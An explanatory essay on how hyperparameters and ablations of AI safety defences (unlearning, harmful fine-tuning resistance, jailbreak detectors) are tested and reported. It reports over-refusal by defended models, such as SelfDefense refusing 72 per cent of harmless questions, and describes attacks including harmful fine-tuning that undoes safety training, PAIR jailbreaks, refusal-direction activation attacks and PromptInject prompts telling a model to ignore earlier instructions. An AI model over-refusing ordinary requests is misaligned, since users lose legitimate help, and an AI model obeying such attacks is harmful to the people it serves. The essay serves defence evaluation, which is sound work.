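# Do AI safety defences need as little tuning as their authors claim? Hyperparameters, ablation studies and how to report them

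## What a defence's hyperparameters are and what an ablation tests

In machine learning, a defence is a method for keeping a model safe or accurate when someone attacks it or when the data shift. It may be a way of training, an edit to a finished model, or a procedure that runs while the model is answering. Some defences help an image classifier label a photograph correctly after an attacker has slightly altered its pixels. Others keep a language model refusing dangerous requests even after a user has retrained it on harmful examples. Researchers often say their defence has few settings to adjust, or that one choice of settings works on every model. This matters to developers because each extra setting can mean more training runs, and a defence that works at only one value of a setting may fail on the next model. To judge such a claim, readers need to know what counts as a setting and which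 settings the experiments varied.

A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose, either directly or with a search procedure. A model's weights are not hyperparameters, because they are learned from data during training.

### A running example

Suppose a team wants to strip knowledge of cyberattacks out of a language model. It fine-tunes the model, which means training the finished model further on a small set of new texts, with a loss (the number that training pushes down) made of two parts:

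loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) move away from their old values on hacking texts. The retain loss stays low as long as the activations on ordinary texts keep their old values. Before the first run, the team has to choose a loss weight α, which sets how much preserving ordinary knowledge counts relative to forgetting. It also has to choose a target layer (the layer where it measures the activations), a learning rate (the size of each update to the model's weights) and a number of training steps.

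A configuration is one complete assignment of values, such as α = 100, layer 7, a learning rate of 0.00005 and 150 steps. If the team recommends those values in its released code, they are the default. A sweep is a set of runs over many configurations. A full grid of five loss weights, four layers, three learning rates and three training lengths has 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 configurations. The team's tuning budget is the number of configurations it tries before it picks one to report. Sweeps can be much smaller than that grid. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a defence that redirects activations while the model runs. To move it to a new model, a team runs a script that tries pairs of a layer and a coefficient, with one evaluation per pair.

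The example simplifies Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), a method for removing hazardous knowledge that *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced along with a test for that knowledge. CUT's loss has the form above. The method gives the original model two prompts, one addressing it as a novice at some topic and one as an expert, and subtracts the expert activations from the novice activations. The difference is a direction that represents not knowing the topic. The forget loss is the squared distance between the new model's activations on hazardous text and the original model's activations on the same text plus c times that direction. The retain loss is the squared distance between the two models' activations on ordinary text. The real method therefore needs one more number than the toy version, the multiplier c. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes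 CUT's successor, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), as a controlled perturbation of activations in a short window of layers.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an "unspecified" algorithm, which still has some hyperparameters open, from a "fully-specified" one, which has a value for each. The distinction also applies well to defences. A developer always deploys a fully specified defence, but a claim of minimal tuning is about the unspecified method and covers every configuration a sensible user might pick. A good score at the default is therefore not enough to establish the claim.

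### Which choices count

The function in CUT's pseudocode takes two hyperparameters, the numbers c and α, along with two sets of texts. The target layer appears only in a comment beside the code, and the learning rate and number of steps do not appear. The prose around the code describes further choices. CUT updates only the target layer and the two layers before it, and it uses Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the ordinary text. Its designers had also collected texts closer in subject to the hazardous ones, but they chose Wikitext because the method worked better with it. In effect they tuned that choice too, although hardly anyone would list it as a hyperparameter.

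Choices like these fall into three groups:

- The method's own hyperparameters exist only because the defence does. In CUT they are α, c and the target layer.
- Inherited training settings come with any fine-tuning: learning rate, number of steps, batch size, weight decay. Researchers commonly copy them from earlier work.
- Fixed design choices are things that the designers could have varied but held constant and usually did not count, such as the three-layer window, the source of the ordinary text or the random seed.

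Convention determines which settings count as hyperparameters. If one team sweeps the target layer and the next team copies the best-performing layer without mentioning it, the method seems to have one fewer hyperparameter.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models withstand harmful modification, tunes several defences, including Booster. Booster adds a term to the training loss to shrink the gain from a single step of harmful fine-tuning. The benchmark's sweep of Booster covers twelve hyperparameters, of which only the weight of the added term and the size of the simulated harmful step are specific to Booster. The other ten are the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs (passes through the data), weight decay, learning-rate schedule, two settings of LoRA (a fine-tuning technique that trains a small number of added parameters), two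 sample counts and the maximum text length. Booster can therefore defensibly be described as having either two hyperparameters or twelve, depending on whether those ten are counted.

### The defender's settings and the attacker's

The hyperparameters discussed so far are set by the defender, but an attacker who fine-tunes the defended model to bring the hazardous knowledge back also picks a learning rate and a number of steps. "Robust to hyperparameters" may refer to either set. It can mean that the defence works over a wide range of its own settings, which affects how much tuning it needs, or that it survives a wide range of the attacker's settings, which affects how much protection it gives. A defence can be robust in one of these senses without being robust in the other.

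This ambiguity appears in *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), which repairs a model after harmful fine-tuning by setting to zero the weights that matter most for harmful answers. The paper criticises earlier defences for a "hyper-parameter sensitive issue", meaning that they fail when the later fine-tuning uses a large learning rate or many epochs. Antidote is designed to be agnostic to those fine-tuning hyperparameters, but it has one of its own, the mask ratio, which is the share of weights that it zeroes. The researchers set this to 0.2 by default and to 0.05 on the mathematics dataset GSM8K, so a defence that is agnostic to fine-tuning hyperparameters may still need tuning itself.

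Who controls the later fine-tuning depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker can do and what counts as success. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, survey fine-tuning as a service, where a customer uploads data and a company does the training. The customer controls the data, but the company sets the learning rate and must choose one that lets the model learn the customer's task. Once a developer publishes the weights, the attacker controls both the data and the training settings. Hossain and colleagues assume this worse case. Their simulated attacker searches learning rates from one millionth to one thousandth and training lengths from 16 to 1,024 steps, with 40 tries for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack.

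### Two scores and an opponent

A defence has at least two scores to tune for, one for safety and one for utility (how well the defended model still does ordinary tasks), whereas a translation system usually has one main score and a fixed test set. In their survey, Huang and colleagues call the two goals resistance (the model gives few harmful answers after fine-tuning) and stability (it performs about as well on the customer's task as it would have without the defence). In work on hazardous knowledge, the safety score is usually accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where lower is better. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25 per cent right by guessing. For utility, *ICCU* (2026) is typical in using MMLU, a general exam across 57 subjects, to detect damage to the model's other abilities.

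When a defence is scored on both safety and utility, "the best configuration" is undefined until someone decides how much utility they would give up for how much safety. In the running example, setting α = 0 removes the protection for ordinary knowledge, and the model may end up guessing on both tests. With a very large α, the model barely changes and keeps its knowledge of hacking. Two teams could tune the same defence carefully and honestly and still recommend different values between these extremes.

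An opponent makes a defence harder to tune. The defender chooses a configuration, d, and the attacker chooses another, a. The resulting harmfulness score, H(d, a), measures how far the model's answers comply with harmful requests. The defender wants a d that keeps H(d, a) small for every feasible a, while utility stays above some floor. But the defender has to fix d first, and the attacker then chooses a with access to the defended model. The most damaging a may differ from one d to another, so each change to the defence calls for a new search over attacks. When Hossain and colleagues tune a defence, they first find the strongest configuration of an attack on the undefended model, then tune the defence against that attack, and finally run a new search for attacks on the defended model. An attack designed or tuned against the particular defence under test is called an adaptive attack.

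### What an ablation tests

Claims about settings usually rest on an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes a part or setting of a method to see how much the result depends on it. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), Newell brought the term to technical systems to mean studying components by removing them. The same paper criticises researchers for now applying it to a wide range of experiments, often to justify a design after the fact. Of the 230 ablations that Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected from 83 conference papers for *AblationBench*, 59 per cent modified something and 41 per cent removed something.

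A component ablation removes part of a defence. For example, the team deletes the retain loss, trains again and compares the results. A sensitivity study keeps every part and varies a value, such as the retain loss's weight α, which the team might set to 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. The ablation shows whether the retain loss is worth having, and the sensitivity study shows how carefully the team has to set its weight. A table showing that every part of a defence contributes is therefore no evidence that the defence is easy to tune. The two methods overlap at α = 0, which is the same as deleting the retain loss, and *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) likens an ablation study to a grid search over on/off hyperparameters.

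In *Antidote*, Huang and colleagues report both kinds of experiment under one heading. They try six mask ratios from 0.01 to 0.25, which is a sensitivity study. They also replace the harmful texts used to choose which weights to zero with the customer's data or harmless data, which is a component ablation by substitution. Elsewhere, they vary the learning rate and number of epochs of the later fine-tuning. A reader could cite any of these experiments as evidence of "robustness to hyperparameters", but each would support a different claim.

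Removing part of a defence can also make its other settings unsuitable. If the team deletes the retain loss but keeps a learning rate that suited the full method, a worse result might come from the missing loss or from the unsuitable rate. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a chapter of the *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* by Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023), distinguishes three roles a hyperparameter can have in an experiment. The presence of the retain loss is the "scientific" hyperparameter, the one whose effect the experiment measures. The learning rate is a "nuisance" hyperparameter, which the team has to retune for each variant to make the comparison fair. Whatever the team holds constant is "fixed", and fixed hyperparameters "create caveats for any conclusions". The same learning rate can be a nuisance hyperparameter in one study and fixed in another.

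### The defence families

Five families of defence recur in the debate, and the distinctions above look a little different in each.

**Adversarial training of image classifiers.** An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Adversarial training attacks the model's training images, changing each pixel by no more than a set limit, and then trains the model on the altered images. The pixel limit, the number of attack steps and the step size describe an attack, but they are hyperparameters of the defence because the defender chooses them, and a real attacker can use different values.

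**Training for the worst-off group.** These methods defend against shifts in data, which may happen without an attacker. A classifier that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them does well on average but fails on cows at the beach. The methods give extra weight during training to the groups or examples with the highest loss. Researchers judge them by both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group.

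**Unlearning of hazardous knowledge.** The running example is a defence of this type. Unlearning aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, whereas most safety training aims to make the model refuse harmful requests. If someone tricks the model into answering after unlearning, it should have little useful information to give.

**Resistance to harmful fine-tuning.** A small number of harmful examples in a fine-tuning dataset can undo a model's safety training. Some defences strengthen the model beforehand (Booster), some change the fine-tuning itself, and some repair the model afterwards (Antidote). Only the first kind helps much once the weights are published, because the developer no longer controls fine-tuning or anything after it. Several defences simulate an attacker during training, and implementations of the same defence can differ in how they do this. The original code for TAR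 simulates 64 steps of an attack, while another team's version simulates one.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak detector scores the prompt, the answer or the model's activations, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. This threshold is a hyperparameter, and lowering it catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless requests.

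### Where opinions divide

Some researchers consider it a merit for a defence to have few settings. Others would measure how much the results depend on tuning and give little weight to the number of settings. More sceptical researchers think only tests against an attacker who adapts to the defence count, whatever the defender's settings. Others would tune every defence fully and disclose what the tuning required. They disagree about whether settings that work on one model or dataset also work on another, what a count of hyperparameters leaves out, and how to design and report an ablation.

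## The case for defences with few hyperparameters

Each additional hyperparameter multiplies the work of tuning a defence. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, report that one training run of their "bottleneck" defence takes about 30 minutes on four H100 processors for Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights. If a defence like this had two hyperparameters and a developer tried five values of each, the 25 runs would take about half a day. Four hyperparameters would require 625 runs, which would take about 13 days. The developer would also have to search for attacks on each of the 625 models separately to find the best configuration.

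Developers who are short of time will skip tuning and use the default settings. That already happens with optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training. *Tuning-Free Stochastic Optimization* (Khaled and Jin, 2024) points out that the teams behind GPT-3, BLOOM, LLaMA and LLaMA 2 all used the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW, with identical momentum settings. Many developers probably never tune anything, and a defence that works at its default settings will still protect their models.

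Fewer choices also leave less room to overfit a benchmark by picking settings that happen to suit one set of test questions. Suppose that 36 configurations of a defence are equally good, each letting through 14 per cent of attacks in the long run, and that a team tests each one on a separate sample of 100 attacks. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and the lowest of the 36 will usually be near 7 per cent. If the team reports that score, the defence will appear to let through half as many attacks as it really does. A team with only one configuration to test would get the true rate of 14 per cent on average.

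Strictly, this is an argument for a small tuning budget, and having few hyperparameters does not guarantee one. A team can try a thousand values of a single hyperparameter, or redesign the method several times before publishing.

To tune a loss weight or a threshold for safety, a defender also needs examples of attacks, and the attacks that matter may not have been invented yet. A method with no hyperparameters to tune avoids this problem.

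### Four meanings of "minimal tuning"

Researchers use "minimal tuning" and similar phrases for at least four different claims:

- The method has few named hyperparameters. A reader can check this against the description of the method, subject to the conventions about which settings count.
- One configuration serves throughout. The researchers fixed every value once and used it for all their models and datasets.
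- Results change little over a tested range of values. How much this is worth depends on the range.
- The method needs no information that a defender lacks at deployment, such as samples of the coming attack.

Having few hyperparameters does not guarantee that a defence needs little tuning or no extra data. Balancing the groups in a training set adds no hyperparameter to the loss, but it requires a group label for every example. The bottleneck defence has only three named hyperparameters, yet Teo and colleagues changed two of them from model to model. By contrast, *General Adversarial Defense Against Black-box Attacks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) has four loss weights in an image defence and uses the same values for classifying images, labelling individual pixels and locating objects.

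### One configuration on four models

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, have good evidence that a single configuration can serve several models. Their method, SIRL (Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning), relies on a regularity in models that have already had safety training. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), so low entropy means a confident prediction. When the researchers tried jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B, average entropy was 0.477 in the safe answers and 1.161 in the harmful ones. SIRL samples four answers to each prompt and gives each a reward:

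reward = −(average entropy per token)

Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Since the confident answers to harmful prompts are mostly refusals, the model refuses such prompts more often. A penalty with weight β keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The training needs no safety labels, human preferences or separate reward model, so it fits the fourth meaning of minimal tuning as well as the second.

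Shen and colleagues trained four models from two families, each with three to eight billion weights, using the same learning rate, batch size and β. The share of jailbreaks the models resisted rose from 82.8–95.6 per cent before training to 98.7–100 per cent afterwards. Their scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning mostly held steady or rose.

The weak point is the stopping time. Shen and colleagues stopped training every model at 30 steps because they had observed the best balance between safety and capability there. Further training added little safety and raised the risk of refusing harmless requests. The best point fell at around 20 to 30 steps on all four models, which they take as evidence that SIRL is easy to deploy without extensive tuning. That is true for models of this size and kind, but they chose 30 by watching results. Their published training curves track jailbreak resistance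 and accuracy on competition mathematics, both of which also appear in their main comparison. A developer with a new model and no collection of jailbreaks could not repeat the check. So although the training itself uses no labelled attacks, the choice of when to stop appears to have depended on them.

The choice of thirty steps also depends on the other settings. At a batch size of 512, thirty steps use 15,360 prompts. A developer who halved the batch size or raised the learning rate might have to find the stopping point again.

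The evidence on β is better. Shen and colleagues varied it a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01. At the low end the model resisted 99.7 per cent of jailbreaks but lost 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark, and at the high end resistance fell to 93.6 per cent. Between 0.0005 and 0.005 the model did well on both. Because the sweep includes values where the method gets worse, a developer can see where the safe range ends. Even so, Shen and colleagues write in their conclusion that careful tuning remains important, because pushing too strongly towards low entropy leads to over-refusal.

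### Thirty-six configurations of a jailbreak detector

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026) tested more configurations than Shen and colleagues did. Their detector, AlignTree, blocks a prompt if the language model's activations on it resemble those on harmful prompts. It uses two kinds of signal. The first is how far the activations at each layer point along a "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. The second comes from support vector machines, small classifiers that here draw curved boundaries between harmful and harmless activations. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, combines the signals into one score.

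In their sweep of the forest's hyperparameters, Goren and colleagues tried 30, 50 and 70 trees, two maximum depths, three minimum leaf sizes and two minimum split sizes. They ran all 36 combinations on three language models and measured how often PAIR attacks succeeded. PAIR uses one language model to rewrite a harmful request until another model complies. They concluded that sensitivity to these settings was low. The table shows their sweep alongside results from their main experiments, including those for two rival defences: SelfDefense, in which the model judges its own answer, and AutoDefense, in which several language-model agents discuss it.

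| PAIR attacks that succeeded (%) | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignTree, 36 configurations | 14.14 ± 5.44 | 14.19 ± 4.93 | 8.36 ± 3.79 |
| AlignTree, default | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| SelfDefense | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| AutoDefense | 13 | 18 | 16 |
| No defence | 51 | 36 | 14 |

The figures after the ± signs are presumably standard deviations over the 36 configurations, and they are 38, 35 and 45 per cent of their means. Whether this variation is low depends on what the defence is compared with. Without a defence, 51 per cent of the attacks on the Qwen model succeed, so most configurations are probably a large improvement and a spread of five points hardly matters. The spread matters much more when the defence is compared with its rivals. On Qwen, the average configuration let through more attacks than either rival in the table, although Goren and colleagues write that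 the results remain significantly better than those of other leading defences. On Llama, a configuration one standard deviation worse than average would let through about 12 per cent of attacks, close to the 14 per cent that succeed with no defence.

AlignTree still has other advantages over these rivals. On the Qwen model, SelfDefense refused 72 per cent of the harmless questions in a test of physical common sense, and AutoDefense took about 50 times as long as AlignTree to process the PAIR prompts. AlignTree refused almost no harmless questions at any setting in the sweep. Its default configuration does not seem to have been picked to look good on every model, since it scored much better than the average on Qwen but close to it on Gemma and slightly worse on Llama. A developer would still learn more from the worst of the 36 scores than from the average.

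The sweep does not cover any of the steps before the forest. In a separate ablation, Goren and colleagues replaced the curved boundaries of the support vector machines with straight ones. On the smaller model, Qwen, the success rate of requests for malicious code rose from 4 to 61 per cent. On Gemma 3 12B, it fell from 10 to 8 per cent. The shape of the boundary is a fixed design choice, and on Qwen it mattered far more than one would expect from the spread across the 36 forests.

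AlignTree's blocking threshold also differs from model to model. A fixed rule picks the threshold that maximises a score on validation prompts, which gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to catching every attack. The developer doesn't have to choose the threshold, but does need labelled prompts. The forest's training data included PAIR attacks, though not the ones in the test, so the sweep measured sensitivity on a familiar type of attack. The training data did not include PromptInject, a set of prompts that tell the model, for example, to ignore everything earlier. On these prompts, the default configuration gave little protection to two of the three models. The attack success rate was 41 per cent on Qwen, compared with 50 without the defence, and 55 per cent on Gemma 3 4B, compared with 54.

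Goren and colleagues used few signals and lightweight classifiers to reduce overfitting. Their detector reached 98.86 per cent accuracy on unseen prompts of the same kinds as its training data, which supports that reasoning for familiar attacks. The PromptInject results suggest that the reasoning does not extend to unfamiliar attacks.

### How wide is the tested range?

The bottleneck defence protects against an attacker who has the model's weights and switches off refusals by shifting the activations along a single direction. Teo and colleagues insert a narrow passage between two layers of the model. In Llama 2 7B it squeezes 4,096 numbers into 2,048 and expands them again, which is meant to stop safety from lying along one direction that an attacker could find. They then fine-tune the model with a loss much like the one in the running example:

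loss = refusal loss + α × ordinary-answer loss

On Llama 2, they tried α at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. After the attack, the model still refused 95 to 97 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly refused 28 to 33 per cent of harmless ones. They concluded that the defence is robust to α and does not need significant tuning.

These results cover changes of up to 20 per cent around a value that already worked, on one model. For Gemma 1.1 7B, the same researchers set α to 0.1, a tenth of the Llama value. Their conclusion is partly right, since a developer can skip the fine steps and try only 0.1, 1 and 10, at 10 to 30 minutes per run. But the sweep does not help the developer choose among those three.

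Other choices mattered more than small changes in α. When Teo and colleagues moved the passage from after the first layer to after the last, refusals of harmful requests under attack fell from 95 to 45 per cent. Moving it only to layer 3 (counting from 0) kept that figure at 91 per cent but raised refusals of harmless requests from 30 to 75 per cent. Training took 30 passes through the data for Llama, 5 for Gemma and 20 for Qwen2 7B, and Gemma needed 586 examples of refusals instead of the usual 256. On Qwen2, with the same α and position as on Llama, the defended model refused only 23 per cent of harmful requests under attack, compared with 11 per cent for the undefended one.

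Xu and colleagues seem to have tested a far wider range. Their defence trains a network to clean up an image before a classifier receives it. Its loss has nine terms and four weights:

loss = λ₄ × (six terms) + λ₁ × alignment + λ₂ × distance between classes + λ₃ × spread within classes

Xu and colleagues used a grid search on validation data to set λ₁ = 0.1, λ₂ = 1, λ₃ = 0.005 and λ₄ = 50. They tested sensitivity by multiplying all four weights by ten and, separately, by a tenth. Scores changed from their original values by at most 6.1 per cent in classification, 8.0 per cent in pixel labelling and 7.2 per cent in object detection. They concluded that the method is not sensitive to its hyperparameters.

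But multiplying every weight by ten only multiplies the whole loss by ten. It doesn't move the minimum or change the ratios between the weights, which determine how the terms trade off. Xu and colleagues also trained with Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients (the slopes that training follows downhill), so a loss ten times larger produces almost the same updates. Their experiment therefore comes close to training the same network three times. To test the weights, they would have had to change one while keeping the others fixed.

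The changes in score are surprisingly large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy under a standard attack fell from 81.4 per cent to 78.2 with the smaller weights and 77.5 with the larger ones. Five rival defences in the same comparison scored between 78.5 and 80.0, so a change the researchers considered minor would have moved their method from first place to sixth. Random differences between training runs may account for part of the drop, in which case the method's lead over its rivals is less certain than it appears. The paper's better evidence for minimal tuning is that one set of weights worked on three tasks and six datasets, although the number of passes through the data and the batch size changed between them.

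A more basic difficulty in reusing a configuration from the three language-model papers is that each gives two values for one of its settings. Goren and colleagues report a threshold of 0.88 for Qwen2.5 7B in one place and 0.59 in another. Shen and colleagues list 50 training steps in their table of settings and 30 in the text below it. Teo and colleagues give both 2,048 and 64 for the width of the passage in Llama 2.

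### The strictest meaning: tuning-free optimisation

Optimisation theory has a much more demanding definition of a method that needs no tuning. Khaled and Jin compare algorithms with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which minimises a function by taking repeated steps along a noisy estimate of the downhill direction. The best step size depends on constants of the problem, such as the distance from the starting point to the minimum, the steepness of the function and the amount of noise. Usually nobody knows these constants exactly, but people can often give a lower and an upper bound for each. Khaled and Jin call an algorithm tuning-free if, given only those bounds, it guarantees

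error ≤ ι × (error of SGD with its best settings)

where the factor ι (iota) may grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of steps and of each upper bound divided by its lower bound. The logarithm is what makes loose bounds acceptable. If the upper bound is a thousand times the lower one, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 7. If it is a million times the lower one, the logarithm is about 14. A penalty in proportion to the ratio itself would grow a thousandfold between these two cases, and people would be back to needing accurate guesses.

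Some algorithms meet this definition when the minimum lies within a region of known size. One of them, DoG, computes each step size by dividing the furthest it has travelled so far by the square root of the sum of the squared gradients. DoG still needs the user to supply a first guess at the distance, but it counts as tuning-free because a very low guess worsens its performance only slightly.

Khaled and Jin prove that, without a limit on the region, no algorithm can be a tuning-free version of SGD, even for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. Such an algorithm would have to stay within the logarithmic factor of well-tuned SGD from any starting distance, using only noisy gradients, and every algorithm fails to do so on some problem consistent with the bounds. This rules out a guarantee for all problems, but an algorithm could still perform well on most of them.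 Several methods are tuning-free when the gradients contain no noise, and DoG is tuning-free when the noise is small enough relative to the signal. For functions that are not convex, which include the losses of neural networks, Khaled and Jin give a tuning-free method that matches SGD's best known rate with high probability, but they prove that no tuning-free method can match its best rate for the average error.

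"Parameter-free" is an older term with a different meaning. A parameter-free method approaches the minimum of a convex function at nearly the rate of well-tuned SGD without being given the distance to the minimum. The usual definition still allows the method to use G, a limit on the size of the gradients, but a method that does so is only partly parameter-free. Many methods need neither the distance nor G, but they can have weaker guarantees. In online learning, where an opponent may choose the data, earlier proofs show that such a method must have either a potentially exponential loss or a bound that grows with the cube of the distance, whereas the bound for well-tuned SGD grows in proportion to the distance.

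These theorems are not about defences, so they offer only an analogy, but it is helpful because a researcher who applies the definition must state how loosely the user may guess, which well-tuned method the result should match, and how large a shortfall is acceptable. Teo and colleagues' sweep of α shows that a guess is good enough within a range whose top is 1.5 times its bottom, yet the values they chose for different models differ by a factor of ten. Shen and colleagues' sweep of β supports a tenfold range. Xu and colleagues' test nominally spans a hundredfold range, but it does not vary the balance between the loss terms.

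The analogy with optimisers is weakest on how much worse the default settings can acceptably be than tuned ones. An optimiser has a single error to reduce, and an error seven times larger may be tolerable because more steps will shrink it. But if a well-tuned defence lets through 1 per cent of attacks and the default lets through 7 per cent, further training may not close the gap. An attacker who can keep trying will probably get through either defence, but sooner with the default.

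## The case for measuring dependence on tuning instead of counting hyperparameters

Some researchers measure how much a method's results worsen when one configuration is used for every case, instead of counting its hyperparameters. Most of their work concerns optimisers and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The same measures would suit defences, with language models or datasets replacing the simulated environments of reinforcement learning.

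### Ten hyperparameters can need less tuning than two

The hyperparameter count for a single method can differ even within one paper. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026), which compares optimisers, lists three hyperparameters for NAdamW, a variant of Adam, in one table and seven in another. For Muon, a newer optimiser, it lists five and nine.

A count also treats all hyperparameters as equally important. *GROM* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose formula contains four adjustable numbers. Two of them affect the result only through their ratio, so the method has three free hyperparameters. Raising one of these, the edit strength, lifts the forgetting score from 0.199 to 0.866 with almost no loss of utility. A hundredfold change in another, the ridge scale, moves the overall score by 0.005, less than the difference between random seeds.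 Changing which layers are edited moved the score from 0.492 to 0.747 in one test, although this choice is not one of the three hyperparameters.

Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, measured how much six standard algorithms gain from tuning on 38 datasets. Their measure for a single dataset is

tunability = error with the default − error with the best configuration for that dataset

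and an algorithm's tunability is the average over the datasets. As the default, they tried both the one that comes with the software and the single configuration that does best on average. They couldn't run every configuration, so they trained random forests on the results of up to half a million runs per algorithm and used the forests' predictions. The gains below are in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

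| Algorithm | Hyperparameters | Gain over best single configuration | Gain over software's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| Elastic net | 2 | 0.024 | 0.069 |
| Decision tree | 4 | 0.012 | 0.038 |
| Support vector machine | 4 | 0.042 | 0.056 |
| Random forest | 6 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Gradient boosting | 10 | 0.014 | 0.043 |

Gradient boosting has ten hyperparameters and gains less from tuning than the elastic net, which has two. The random forest has six and gains no more than nearest neighbours, which has one.

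The result also depends heavily on the default. An elastic net user who keeps the software's default loses 0.069, but a better default would recover 0.045 of that without tuning for individual datasets. A method can therefore seem to need tuning merely because its designers chose a poor default.

This table overstates how well the best single configuration performs, because Probst and colleagues chose it using the same 38 datasets on which they tested it. When they chose it on nine-tenths of the datasets and tested it on the rest, the elastic net's tunability rose from 0.024 to 0.037. A developer with a new dataset should expect a loss closer to 0.037.

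### Sensitivity and effective dimensionality

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, always compare tuning with the best single configuration, so a poor default does not affect their measure. They begin by putting scores from different environments on a common scale. Without this step one environment would swamp the others, since a well-tuned agent may collect an average reward of 2,300 in one and 33 in another. In each environment,

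normalised score = (score − P5) / (P95 − P5)

where P5 and P95 are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores there, over all the algorithms and configurations in the experiment. Writing Γ(e, h) for the normalised score of configuration h in environment e, they define hyperparameter sensitivity as

Φ = averageₑ [ maxₕ Γ(e, h) ] − maxₕ [ averageₑ Γ(e, h) ]

The first term is the per-environment tuned score, which is the average score after picking the best configuration for each environment. The second is the cross-environment tuned score, which is the best average score that any single configuration achieves. Φ is never negative, because tuning for each environment can always include the shared configuration as an option. It is zero when one configuration is best in every environment.

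Apart from the normalisation, Φ is the same quantity as average tunability over the best single configuration. For any other default,

tunability = Φ + (score of best single configuration − score of default)

A developer can remove the part in brackets once, by finding a better default. Removing Φ means tuning again for every new case.

Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even though one needs careful tuning of a single hyperparameter and the other needs careful tuning of dozens. Adkins and colleagues therefore add a second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality. They start from the best single configuration and hold as many hyperparameters as possible at its values in every environment. They tune the rest for each environment, on condition that

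average score ≥ 0.95 × average score with everything tuned

The effective dimensionality is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must be tuned to meet this condition. The 95 per cent figure is a convention that users are invited to change. A developer who cares about rare failures might want 99 per cent.

### A worked example

Suppose Defence A has one hyperparameter with three possible values, and a team tests it on two language models. The scores are normalised, and higher is better.

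| Defence A | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Middle value | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| High value | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

If the team tuned for each model, it would choose the low value for model 1 and the high value for model 2, for an average score of 0.9. The best single value averages 0.6, so the sensitivity is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. No single value reaches 95 per cent of the tuned score, which is 0.855, so the effective dimensionality is 1.

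Defence B has five hyperparameters. Its average is 0.82 with tuning for each model and 0.80 with its best single configuration, so its sensitivity is 0.02. The single configuration already passes the 95 per cent threshold of 0.779, so the defence's effective dimensionality is 0.

A looks simpler than B because it has a fifth as many hyperparameters. But B scores 0.80 without tuning and A only 0.60, so a developer who won't tune should choose B. A is the better choice for a developer who can spend three tuning runs on each new model, which is enough to raise its score to 0.9.

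Sensitivity doesn't account for the work of finding B's good configuration. With three values for each of the five hyperparameters, a full grid has 3⁵ = 243 configurations to run on each model. A's low and middle values also count as equally good under this measure because both average 0.6, although the low value leaves model 2 with a score of only 0.3. A developer who has to protect both models would probably prefer the middle value.

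### Normalisation in PPO

Adkins and colleagues tried their measures on PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Programmers often add normalisation to PPO, rescaling the numbers it learns from. Rewards vary greatly in size between environments, so rescaling them should let the same step size work in more environments.

The researchers compared plain PPO with six normalised variants. They varied four hyperparameters: the step sizes of PPO's two networks, the weight of a term that encourages exploration, and a number that controls how far into the future the reward estimates extend. Testing five values of each gave 625 configurations. They ran each algorithm 200 times with each configuration in each of five environments, where simulated bodies learn to move, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

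None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. The three that normalise the advantage (an estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour) raised both. One that compressed the targets for predicted rewards lowered the tuned score. The two that normalise the agent's observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell.

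In two of the three advantage variants, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score did. The best single configuration's score equals the tuned score minus sensitivity, so that score must have fallen. These two variants would have helped someone tuning for each environment, but plain PPO would have been better for someone who wanted one configuration for all five. A standard results table, which lists only tuned scores, would have made both variants look like improvements.

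These two variants are about equally sensitive, but they differ in effective dimensionality. One performs better than the other when people tune only one or two hyperparameters.

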